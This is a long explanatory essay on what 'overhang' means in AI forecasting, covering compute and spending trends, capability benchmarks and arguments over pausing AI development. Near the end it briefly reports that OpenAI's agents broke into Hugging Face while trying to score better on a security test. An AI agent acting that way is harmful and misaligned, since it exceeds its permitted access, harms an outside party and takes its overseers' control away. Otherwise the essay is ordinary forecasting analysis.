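Cotra, however, moved her dates earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her original forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. In August 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) put the chance at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training AI on short tasks, and faster progress than she had expected. She still listed the need for massive investment among the reasons it might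 take longer. Astral Codex Ten attributes part of the change to Davidson's work, in which investment responds to what AI can already do.

### Davidson's "wake up"

Davidson's model, released in early 2023, includes a moment when governments, investors and technology companies "wake up" to what advanced AI could be worth. Spending grows at roughly its existing pace until then, after which everyone tries to expand as fast as physically possible. He thought AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks might add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, compared with about $100 billion a year going into chip research and $20 billion into AI software research.

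The model splits spending on the largest run into the world's total spending on AI computing and the share that goes to that run. Total spending can rise only as fast as factories make chips. Davidson estimated this growth at about 22% a year, based on the recent growth of the chip maker TSMC (14% to 29% a year), munitions production in the Second World War (mostly 20% to 45%) and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The largest run's share can grow much faster, because a developer can take over chips that already exist.

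He thought a single run could realistically use at most about 10% of a year's worth of the world's computing, for example 30% of all suitable chips for four months. In 2022 that came to between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest publicly known run had used about 2 × 10^24, so there was room for a sudden jump by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. By 2030, though, he expected spending on the largest run to rise 400-fold and the world's computing only fivefold. That would shrink the room about 80-fold, to a factor of roughly 10 to 100, so the later a sudden jump came, the smaller it could be.

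Davidson's central guess was that, after wake-up, one run's share of the world's chips would grow at 75% a year. Adding the 22% gives a continuous rate of 97%, or 2.6-fold growth a year. (Another passage in the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that the share might grow tenfold every two years, which would make the total about 3.7-fold.) Even this emergency pace of 2.6-fold is below the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports, so his central case contains no spending jump by the yardstick above.

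His faster case does include a sudden jump. He thought it conceivable that, with enough effort, a single run's share could grow a hundredfold in one year, perhaps because one company bought most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, that would put the company about 1.9 years ahead of the trend. If AI that can do all tasks needed only a hundred times more compute than AI that can do 20% of them, one such purchase could be enough to close the gap. He noted that developers can prevent this by scaling up early, before AI becomes very capable, although doing so might itself draw everyone's attention to AI.

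The forecasts disagree enormously about how long a hundredfold rise in spending on the largest run would take.

| Forecast | Growth in spending | Time to rise 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2020 | A single step after GPT-3 | Months |
| Davidson, 2023, after waking up | 2.6-fold a year | 4.7 years |
| Cotra, 2020, for the years from 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 17 years |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Doubles every 8.4 years | 56 years |

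By a rough calculation, spending supplies almost two-thirds of the growth in effective compute in Davidson's takeoff. Besides the 97% from spending, he has chips getting cheaper at about 25% a year and algorithms improving at about 31%. All three together make effective compute grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the 10,000-fold gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do them all takes six years to close. In his simulations, AI that automates part of AI research cuts the time by a factor of about 2.5, which would make it 2.4 years here, close to his best guess of three. Davidson remarked in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that taking a larger share of the world's chips "can only go on for so long!" Once one run has taken all the chips it can, growth falls to 2.2-fold a year from the remaining sources, before counting any help from AI.

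Davidson's estimates allow for very fast change with almost no discontinuity. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would go from 20% to 100% of tasks in less than a year, and using more of the world's chips plays a central part in those cases. But he gave only about a 6% chance of a substantial discontinuity near human level, meaning more than ten years of previous progress at once. He stressed that these numbers were not robust. Within months of their release, a post on Astral Codex Ten said that his guess of 2034 for when companies and governments would wake up was much too late, and that they would probably wake up gradually.

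### The two versions side by side

A spending overhang gives more warning than a hardware overhang. A company planning a training run 100 times larger has to order chips, find electrical power and explain the cost to its board, and these preparations leave evidence. A hardware overhang can end without warning when somebody discovers the missing algorithm. But the evidence of spending shows only how large the next model will be, and its new skills may still come as a surprise.

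| | Hardware overhang | Spending overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How far existing computing exceeds what the new program needs, which nobody knows beforehand | Affordable budget divided by current budget; a 100-fold gap is worth about 1.9 to 3.3 years of trend |
| Speed | Hours to copy the program, perhaps months to free the machines | Months if chips are available, years if factories must expand |
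| Warning signs | Few; the insight may come without notice | Scaling laws, capital budgets, chip orders and new data centers |
| Who can act first | Whoever finds the program, possibly a small group | The few companies and governments that can pay and get the chips |
| What follows | Many or faster copies at once, which may speed up AI research | One much larger model and many copies of it, then growth at the pace of chips, methods and revenue |

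## Did capabilities jump after 2020 as either version predicted?

Jones's forecast is easier to check because it came with a rough deadline. He expected GPT-3 to trigger training runs 100 times larger within months. Nine months later, a commenter under *Are we in an AI overhang?* observed that nobody had announced one. Google had published a model with many times more parameters than GPT-3, but no publicised project had come close to using 100 times GPT-3's compute.

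Jones agreed. He called his own post "shrill", regretted not making more concrete predictions, and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He read "measured in months" as 18 months at most, and now thought a hundredfold increase in that time very unlikely, though he still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold one. He attributed his mistake to assuming that GPT-3 had changed other people's minds about as drastically as his own. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed in the gap, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had proved much harder than he expected, and he was "not unhappy about this".

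Even the tenfold increase he still thought possible would barely have counted as a jump, because training runs grew tenfold about every 19 months in the following years.

### Training runs since GPT-3

Another reader of the post put GPT-3's training compute at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4's at about 2 × 10^25, and Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. The last column below compares these figures with the trend Jones started from, in which the largest runs grew 10.8-fold a year.

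| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Years ahead of the 10.8-fold trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 64 | −1.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 | −2.0 |

Training compute grew a little over fourfold a year after GPT-3, slower than the trend before it. At that pace, developers passed 100 times GPT-3's compute in the second half of 2023, more than three years after GPT-3. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP, about 320 times GPT-3's compute.

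Epoch AI's newest figures, from November 2026, still show the somewhat faster trend of fivefold a year, and a rise of about 10,000-fold among the top five models since 2020. The rise from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was much smaller, at 1,600-fold, probably because GPT-3 was far ahead of its contemporaries, so growth measured from it looks slow.

The most sudden step may therefore have been GPT-3 itself. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, 10^27 FLOP would be enough to repeat GPT-2's training a million times, which puts GPT-2 at about 10^21. OpenAI thus increased its training compute about 300-fold in the 15 months between announcing GPT-2 and publishing GPT-3. At fivefold a year, that would have taken 3.6 years, so GPT-3 arrived about 2.3 years early. The comparison exaggerates the jump, because Google had meanwhile trained a model about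 eight times the size of GPT-2. But the jump helps to explain why Jones, writing two months after it, expected another.

All these figures are uncertain because developers of the leading models rarely publish their compute. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as low-precision. It inferred the figure from the model's benchmark scores, so the figure can't help show whether compute and ability rose together. But the errors would have to be very large for Jones's forecast to be right. If the figure for GPT-4 is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, compute grew between 3.5-fold and 5.7-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Even at the faster rate, a hundredfold increase would take more than two and a half years.

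Spending followed much the same pattern. Jones put the cost of training GPT-3 at $5 million, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, so spending on the largest run took about five years to rise a hundredfold. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high by a factor of two. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 was far too low, since Epoch expects that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost only slightly less than Grok 4. Jones correctly predicted that companies would pay vastly more, but expected them to do it all at once.

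Chip sales come closer to showing a sudden rise in spending. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chip makers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the later pace, a sixfold rise would take two years, so 2023 brought about one extra year of growth. This rise resembles Davidson's "wake up", except that buyers also used the chips to run finished models.

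The chips did not go straight into larger training runs for the best models. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used more but did not clearly outperform the rest. If a spending overhang were driving progress in those years, the best models should have been among the most expensive to train.

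### Measuring what models can do

Epoch AI tracks ability with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different values of α. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.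 Steady progress can therefore look abrupt on a single benchmark, so a combined index is a better place to look for a jump.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It cautions that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so the index is of little use for the years Jones was forecasting. The date of the change is also uncertain, since Epoch AI acknowledges that it looked for a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might be spread over a longer period.

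A later Epoch AI analysis found that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among other models. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

The fitted lines also show a step. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models starts at 137.3, while the line for other models is at about 132.6. This 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. The actual scores show a similar jump. The previous record was 130, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and o1-mini scored 136.6, about ten months ahead of the old pace. But Epoch's 90% intervals for the two lines overlap (133.3 to 140.6 for reasoning models, about 127 to 138 for the others), so the step could be much smaller or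 about twice as large.

Most of the later lead came from the steeper line. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the older line would have reached about 144 if it had continued. The leading models were therefore nearly three years ahead of the older line, and the initial step explains about nine months of that lead. The record shows a small step and then a faster pace, whereas an overhang that developers use up at once should produce a step and then a return to roughly the old pace.

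METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, uses a more tangible measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

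The increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 5.9 doublings, which took 2.4 years. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, they would have taken 3.2 years, so GPT-5 came about nine months ahead of the trend. METR corrected its modelling in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20% and could reduce that lead by two months. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's stricter measure of 80% success. These differences matter less than they seem to, because even a doubling time of 89 days is a fast trend rather than a leap.

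METR's measure has reached its upper limit. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR could not reliably distinguish a model that can do a week's work from one that can do a month's, so a jump at the frontier might go unnoticed.

The two measures give roughly the same pace. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the ECI corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 130 days, which is between METR's two figures.

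### Smooth acceleration or a break?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a break describes the record better than a smooth curve. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data from the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. These included a straight line, an exponential and a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted models from the next six months.

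On every measure except WeirdML, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so we can be fairly confident that progress sped up, and much less confident that it did so in one step.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on that setting. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. If progress was slower elsewhere, these measures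 overstate how general the acceleration was.

### Were reasoning models an overhang?

Reasoning models are the best recent test case because they were clearly something new, and people can describe them as the result of either kind of overhang. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then use post-training to shape how it behaves. For reasoning models, post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

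The case for a hardware overhang is that the new methods got more out of chips developers already had. Epoch AI estimates that they made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a tenfold saving equals about one year of growth, close to the nine-month step in the ECI. Epoch says the tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. Still, it is much smaller than the 256-fold excess in the earlier illustration of a late software breakthrough.

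It also didn't produce the many extra copies that Sandberg and Bostrom had imagined. A reasoning model writes many more words for each answer, so part of the computing saved in training went into producing answers. This heavier computing per answer arrived within the same few months as the new training methods, and Epoch AI does not try to separate their effects.

The case for a spending gap starts with how little compute developers had been putting into post-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much for pre-training. Epoch AI says that with the new methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In its illustration, that means spending another $4 million instead of another $400 million. By one estimate, developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If pre-training and prices stayed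 constant, the budget would grow from Epoch's figures as follows.

| Months | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| 4 | $200 million | $20 million | $220 million |
| 8 | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| 12 | $200 million | $2 billion | $2.2 billion |

Post-training spending grows a hundredfold in eight months while the total budget only doubles. Jones had forecast this rate of growth for whole training runs, but post-training could grow this fast because it started out so small. The next tenfold increase costs another $1.8 billion, so the cheap growth lasts less than a year.

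But before September 2024 developers lacked a mature version of the method, not the willingness to pay for it, and money alone did not let them scale it up afterwards. For example, each earlier GPT model had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and according to Transformer, continuing that pattern with GPT-5 would have required 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

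Epoch AI gives two reasons why OpenAI built GPT-5 by scaling up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Post-training offered a better return on each extra dollar, and OpenAI could not yet expand it to the scale of GPT-4.5. Expanding it takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality training problems that people have to design and collect. OpenAI was also short of time, since Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. Epoch reconstructed this from outside OpenAI, but it fits the scores. GPT-4.5, a much larger pre-trained model of the older kind, scored 137.6 on the ECI in February 2025, only a point above the o1-mini of five months earlier. Less than six months later, GPT-5 scored 150.

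Epoch, relying on press reports of OpenAI's projections, estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of that went to experiments and work other than any one model's final training run. A forecaster who watched only the largest training runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was spending less, just as its models were improving faster.

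Reasoning models are probably best described as a small hardware overhang that opened a spending gap. A new method made existing chips more productive, which gave developers reason to move compute into a stage of training they had neglected. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected post-training compute to keep growing rapidly for not much more than another year. Growth in the index had not slowed by September 2026, when Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167, slightly above the reasoning line. Either the cheap gains lasted longer than the arithmetic suggests, or gains from another source had replaced them.

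### If human-level AI arrives

Both versions are mainly about what happens when AI reaches human level, which hasn't happened yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

A smooth record so far is weak evidence against a hardware overhang, because progress could also be smooth before a late breakthrough. The record does count against the assumption that hardware sits idle while researchers look for ideas. Since 2020, developers have used extra computing to build better models almost every year, as Christiano's argument predicts.

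In the spending version, Jones said that somebody would soon scale up training a hundredfold, and that if they did, the result might be transformative. The first prediction was wrong. Nobody has tested the second in the form he gave it, because by the time training runs were 100 times larger, three years of better methods had changed the models too. The steady growth since 2020 may be the spending overhang closing only as fast as boards approve budgets and factories deliver chips.

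Some of the gap remains, though spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI computing, so their computing can grow faster than chip production for a while as they take a larger share. Once they hold most of the chips, their growth will depend on how quickly chip factories can expand.

A single training run today could use roughly nine times the compute estimated for Grok 4. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Using the whole site for 100 days at a third of its full speed would provide about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the increase over Grok 4 is 1.3 years of progress, less the time it takes to prepare and complete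 the run. Developers may already have achieved part of this increase in runs they have not disclosed. A much larger step would need new buildings, and a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build.

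## What do people mean by "overhang" now, and why does it matter for proposals to pause AI?

By early 2023 people were using "overhang" to mean cheap hardware, unspent budgets and several other things, often without saying which. That March, in the LessWrong post *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Zach Stein-Perlman asked readers to define the term every time they used it or drop it. He had asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, and their answers differed. The most common was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI.

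Stein-Perlman thought that meaning was useless. With perfect methods, a developer could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so an overhang in that sense would exist in almost any state of the field, and no decision depends on it. He wrote that forecasters need to know how much hardware developers use now and how much one laboratory could use if it wanted to. He proposed defining compute overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

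Jones's case fits this definition, as do many others, because it doesn't matter why the training runs are small. Companies might be unwilling to pay for larger ones, busy serving customers, or obeying a law. A legal cap on training runs would therefore create an overhang as soon as developers had the means to exceed it, so the definition is loaded in a debate about whether to have such a cap.

### Before and after human-level AI

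Stein-Perlman's readers used the word in their own ways. One listed seven uses, including the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it, the chance that "a couple hackers in a garage" make a breakthrough, and the chance that controls on compute could change the course of AI. A model can have an overhang in one of these senses but not in another. If it is very expensive to train but cheap to run, it has a large overhang in the first sense, but a couple of hackers couldn't afford to train it.

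Another commenter under *Taboo “compute overhang”* objected that the proposed definition had little to do with Bostrom's question of how fast AI improves once it reaches human level. Bostrom's takeoff begins at AGI and Christiano's begins earlier, so the commenter suggested two terms. A pre-AGI overhang exists if someone could find an algorithm that leads to AGI before training runs reach the largest size developers could manage at short notice. This might be the case because today's algorithms are already enough, given some obvious adjustments and less money than a Manhattan Project, or because a findable insight would put developers in that position. The term therefore covers something close to a spending overhang in the first case and a hardware overhang in the second.

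A post-AGI overhang is the gap between how much intelligence the first AGI gets from its training compute and how much a better design, found with the AGI's help, would get from the same amount. The commenter first described this as a gap in compute, then corrected the description when Stein-Perlman couldn't follow it.

In April 2024, devrandom (2024) returned to the older meaning of "overhang" in the LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. devrandom preferred AI Impacts' definition, in which the hardware for many powerful systems exists by the time the software does, and believed it matched the original use. The post estimates the excess using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 24,000 graphics processors. Each processor can produce about 2,000 tokens a second, enough to run 50 copies of the model at 40 tokens a second each. The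 training cluster could therefore run 24,000 × 50 = 1.2 million copies.

devrandom assumed that an AGI would have the same ratio of training hardware to running hardware, and thought a million cooperating copies might amount to a superintelligence as soon as training ended. The assumption carries most of the weight. If an AGI needs a hundred times as much computing per token as Llama 3, the same cluster runs 12,000 copies. He also named two ways the overhang could be smaller: groups of weaker models might reach AGI first, at a higher hardware cost for each unit of work, or a new method might need smaller training clusters.

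### Unused abilities

The third sense, capability overhang, refers to things existing models can already do but nobody has yet got them to do, rather than to spare chips or money. This makes safety testing harder, because a test may miss a dangerous ability that a more skilful user later draws out of the model.

Companies have lately applied the term to their customers. OpenAI published two definitions in January 2026. *Ending the Capability Overhang* defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and what ordinary users do with them. *AI for self empowerment* defines it as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. The second gap is harder to close, since a firm could use every feature and earn nothing from it.

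To estimate the size of the gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a heavy user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many. Among monthly users of the business version, 19% had never tried its data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. OpenAI admits that this is an imperfect proxy, because comparing users doesn't measure the most a model can do. Someone who wants a recipe doesn't need seven times the reasoning, and even the heaviest users may be far from using all that a model can do.

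The companies also have a commercial reason to talk this way, since a company that sells AI by usage benefits if its customers conclude that they are using too little. Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, presented OpenAI's product plans as an answer to capability overhang. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* noted that Microsoft was making much the same case, that users, not models, are the bottleneck. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had heard the concept repeatedly at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

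Still, unused abilities can come into use quickly. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson recalls arguing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 became compelling in late 2025 mainly because changes to its harness, the software that surrounds a model and lets it carry out long tasks, suddenly made it far more useful. He has since wavered on whether the harness has to come from the company that makes the model, partly because he built one himself. If outsiders can do this, models can become more useful while nobody is training a larger one.

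### Altman's case for speed

All these meanings are mixed together in the argument that pausing AI development would let an overhang build up and make later progress more sudden. The best-known version is by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt. Altman thought AGI would be safest if it came soon and takeoff was slow, and that shorter timelines would probably make takeoff slower "due to less of a compute overhang".

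He didn't define the term, and whether the sentence is true depends on the definition.

In the hardware sense of "overhang," the sooner someone finds the software, the less spare computing power will have built up, as Sandberg argued in 2010.

In the spending sense, the claim that earlier AI means a smaller overhang is closer to false. Davidson expected the room for a sudden increase in the size of the largest training run to shrink during the 2020s, so if AI arrives early, most of the money and chips will still be uncommitted. Scaling up quickly reduces this overhang and also brings AI sooner, so it is easy to credit the early arrival with a reduction that the spending caused.

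The commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought Altman might have meant post-AGI overhang, which does shrink with shorter timelines. Suppose the best possible design needs 10^24 FLOP to train. If AGI arrives when the largest training runs use 10^27 FLOP, there is room for a thousandfold improvement. If it arrives when they use 10^29, there is room for a hundred-thousandfold improvement. But this assumes that the first AGI will take the largest run anyone can afford, whenever it arrives.

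With capability overhang the sentence is simply backwards, because faster progress gives users less time to catch up with what models can do.

Lovely raised a different difficulty in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. Altman later set out to expand the world's supply of AI chips, and more chips let a developer make a bigger leap in both the hardware and spending senses of overhang. A defender could answer that chips in constant use are not in excess. That works against the hardware version only if the chips' owners would refuse to switch them to something better, and they have no reason to refuse.

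### What a three-year pause would build up

Suppose governments ban training runs larger than today's for three years and restrict nothing else. At the growth rates Epoch AI reports, a dollar would then buy 3.3 times as many operations as at the start (1.49^3). If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, each operation would accomplish as much as 27 did at the start. If companies would also have raised their budgets 3.5-fold each year, they would be ready to spend 43 times as much on one run. Multiplying these factors gives an excess of about 3,800-fold in effective compute.

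That is exactly three years of growth on the old trend of 15.6-fold a year, since in this example only the runs have stopped. If developers get back to the old trend within one more year, they make four years of progress in one. They are then three years ahead of where they would be if growth had resumed at the old rate when the pause ended, but only level with where they would be if there had been no pause. A pause can compress progress this way, but it can't make AI reach a given level sooner than it would have without the pause, unless some input grows faster during the pause than it otherwise would have.

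| Sense | If AI arrives sooner | If governments cap training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Less spare computing | The excess grows as chips get cheaper and more numerous |
| Spending overhang | More money and chips still uncommitted | The gap grows as long as budgets and chip stocks do |
| Capability overhang | Users have had less time to catch up | The gap shrinks as users and toolmakers catch up |

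The million copies in devrandom's example are a partial exception to the first row. They are possible because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, so they would be available the day after training with or without an earlier pause.

The case against pausing therefore has to be that a pause gains earlier years at the expense of the more valuable years just before superhuman AI, not that it would speed AI up overall. In *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post from May 2024, RobertM separated the weak claim that an overhang makes a pause less useful than it looks from the strong claim that it makes a pause harmful. The strong claim assumes that most progress on alignment, or making AI systems reliably do what people intend, will come from studying models close to superhuman level. It also assumes that developers would use up the overhang so fast that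 researchers would have less time to study those models.

He disputed only the second premise. People who hold the first usually think the final approach to superhuman AI will take only a couple of years anyway. They would lose much from a pause only if developers then used up the overhang in months. If developers took as long as the approach would have taken without a pause, alignment researchers would lose nothing.

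The strong claim requires a lot, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose the final approach would take two years without a pause and six months after a three-year pause. Alignment researchers would then lose 18 months with the most instructive models and gain three years with older ones. The pause is still worth having if a year of work on older models is worth more than half a year on the newest. Anyone who thinks today's models teach almost nothing about superhuman ones will reject that comparison, and RobertM conceded that people disagree most on this point. He added that a pause also gains time outright if superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended.

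### Would the chips keep coming?

The 3,800-fold figure assumes that a pause affects only training runs. RobertM thought this was wrong. If the largest developers stop training larger models, they buy fewer chips, and chip makers then invest less in new designs and factories. Less money goes into research and the tools for very large runs, and fewer people enter the field. Many of these steps must happen in sequence, so catching up after the pause might take developers nearly as long as making the same progress without it.

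Chip makers' quarterly output of AI computing rose sixfold during 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which partly supports his argument. If a pause had begun in 2022, much of that hardware probably would not exist.

One of his commenters imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia releases three more generations of graphics cards. If each generation was four times better than the last, as one recent generation had been at running models, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute by the end. Algorithms had improved at least as fast as hardware, so the commenter multiplied by 64 again to get 4,096. Companies' willingness to spend would also double every year, adding a factor of eight and bringing the total increase to about 32,000 times. The commenter thought any cautious person should recognise this as a dangerous discontinuity.

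The figure is too high because it assumes a fourfold improvement in hardware each year, far above Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49-fold a year for performance per dollar. With Epoch's rate, threefold annual gains in algorithms and the commenter's own assumption that budgets double each year, the total over three years is 3.3 × 27 × 8, or about 700-fold. At the usual 15.6-fold a year, that is 2.4 years of progress, so developers who used it all overnight would still be seven months behind where they would have been without the pause. Developers would also still be behind on the commenter's figures, which put the normal growth in spending at threefold a year. On that trend, 32,000-fold is 2.7 years of progress after a three-year pause. But 2.4 years of progress overnight would still be a shock, and the commenter was right about that narrower point.

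This would take time, however. About 26-fold of the 700-fold is physical compute, which someone has to assemble. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each further tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time between starting a project and releasing its product. Epoch also expects investors to check the returns on one model before they pay for a larger one. After three years without a larger model, they would have no recent returns to check.

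After a pause, developers could assemble chips for training much faster if the chips were already in data centers answering customers' questions than if factories still had to make them. The commenters expected the chips to be in data centers already, because Nvidia sold chips for video games long before it sold them for AI, people would go on using finished models during a pause, and chip makers' existing commitments would keep research going for a few years. RobertM replied that chip makers had been cautious about expanding even during a boom and would be more so if their biggest customers cut back.

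The two sides were partly discussing different kinds of pause. One commenter under *Against “argument from overhang risk”* granted that RobertM's logic holds if governments stop AI research altogether, but thought only a cap on the largest training runs was realistic. Such a cap, in this commenter's view, would leave "90% of the problem", because better algorithms and more chips would arrive almost on schedule. Another commenter preferred to delay chip factories, arguing that time lost when a large factory opens five years late is much harder to make up than time lost on software. Of the measures in the thread, this one acts most directly on hardware and spending overhangs, because the spare chips would never be made.

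Conditions in 2026 support the commenters' view of demand. Newman (2026) called his May review of the forces behind AI progress *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. In a shortage, customers are ready to take any chips that a cap on training frees. In September, after several heads of AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, by the asset manager Invesco, attributed growing demand for compute to better models and wider adoption. Invesco thought a slowdown would threaten the first, but expected adoption to keep total demand rising as today's abilities get cheaper. That is one investor's opinion, and nobody has yet tested it with a real pause.

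Some recent proposals would deliberately keep the chips in use. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested temporarily pausing improvements to the most capable models. Governments could enforce the pause by, for example, requiring companies to use all their compute to run finished models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes having independent auditors check how AI companies use their compute, then moving much of it out of research on new capabilities. In its example, the share of compute used for that research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

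The overhang such a plan would create is easy to calculate. On the day the rule lapses, the company in the example could multiply its capabilities research by 3.4 without buying any chips. That equals nine months of growth in compute at a rate of fivefold a year, and more if the company's stock of chips has grown in the meantime. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable, which would also keep the rule from lapsing.

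### Overhang in the 2026 debate

Altman's position has moved, though less than it seems. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score better on a security test, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had already written in the 2023 post that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important, and that the most advanced projects might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of compute. He used overhang there to argue for starting early, though readers often thought he was arguing against ever stopping.

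In 2023 Altman had argued for moving quickly to keep the overhang smaller. Thompson used the word in September 2026 to oppose a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the frontier. He accepts that the concern for safety is sincere, but argues that a slower pace would also suit the leading laboratories. Their models have improved so quickly, he writes, that several overhangs have formed, beginning with the capability overhang, and slowing the models down would reduce them.

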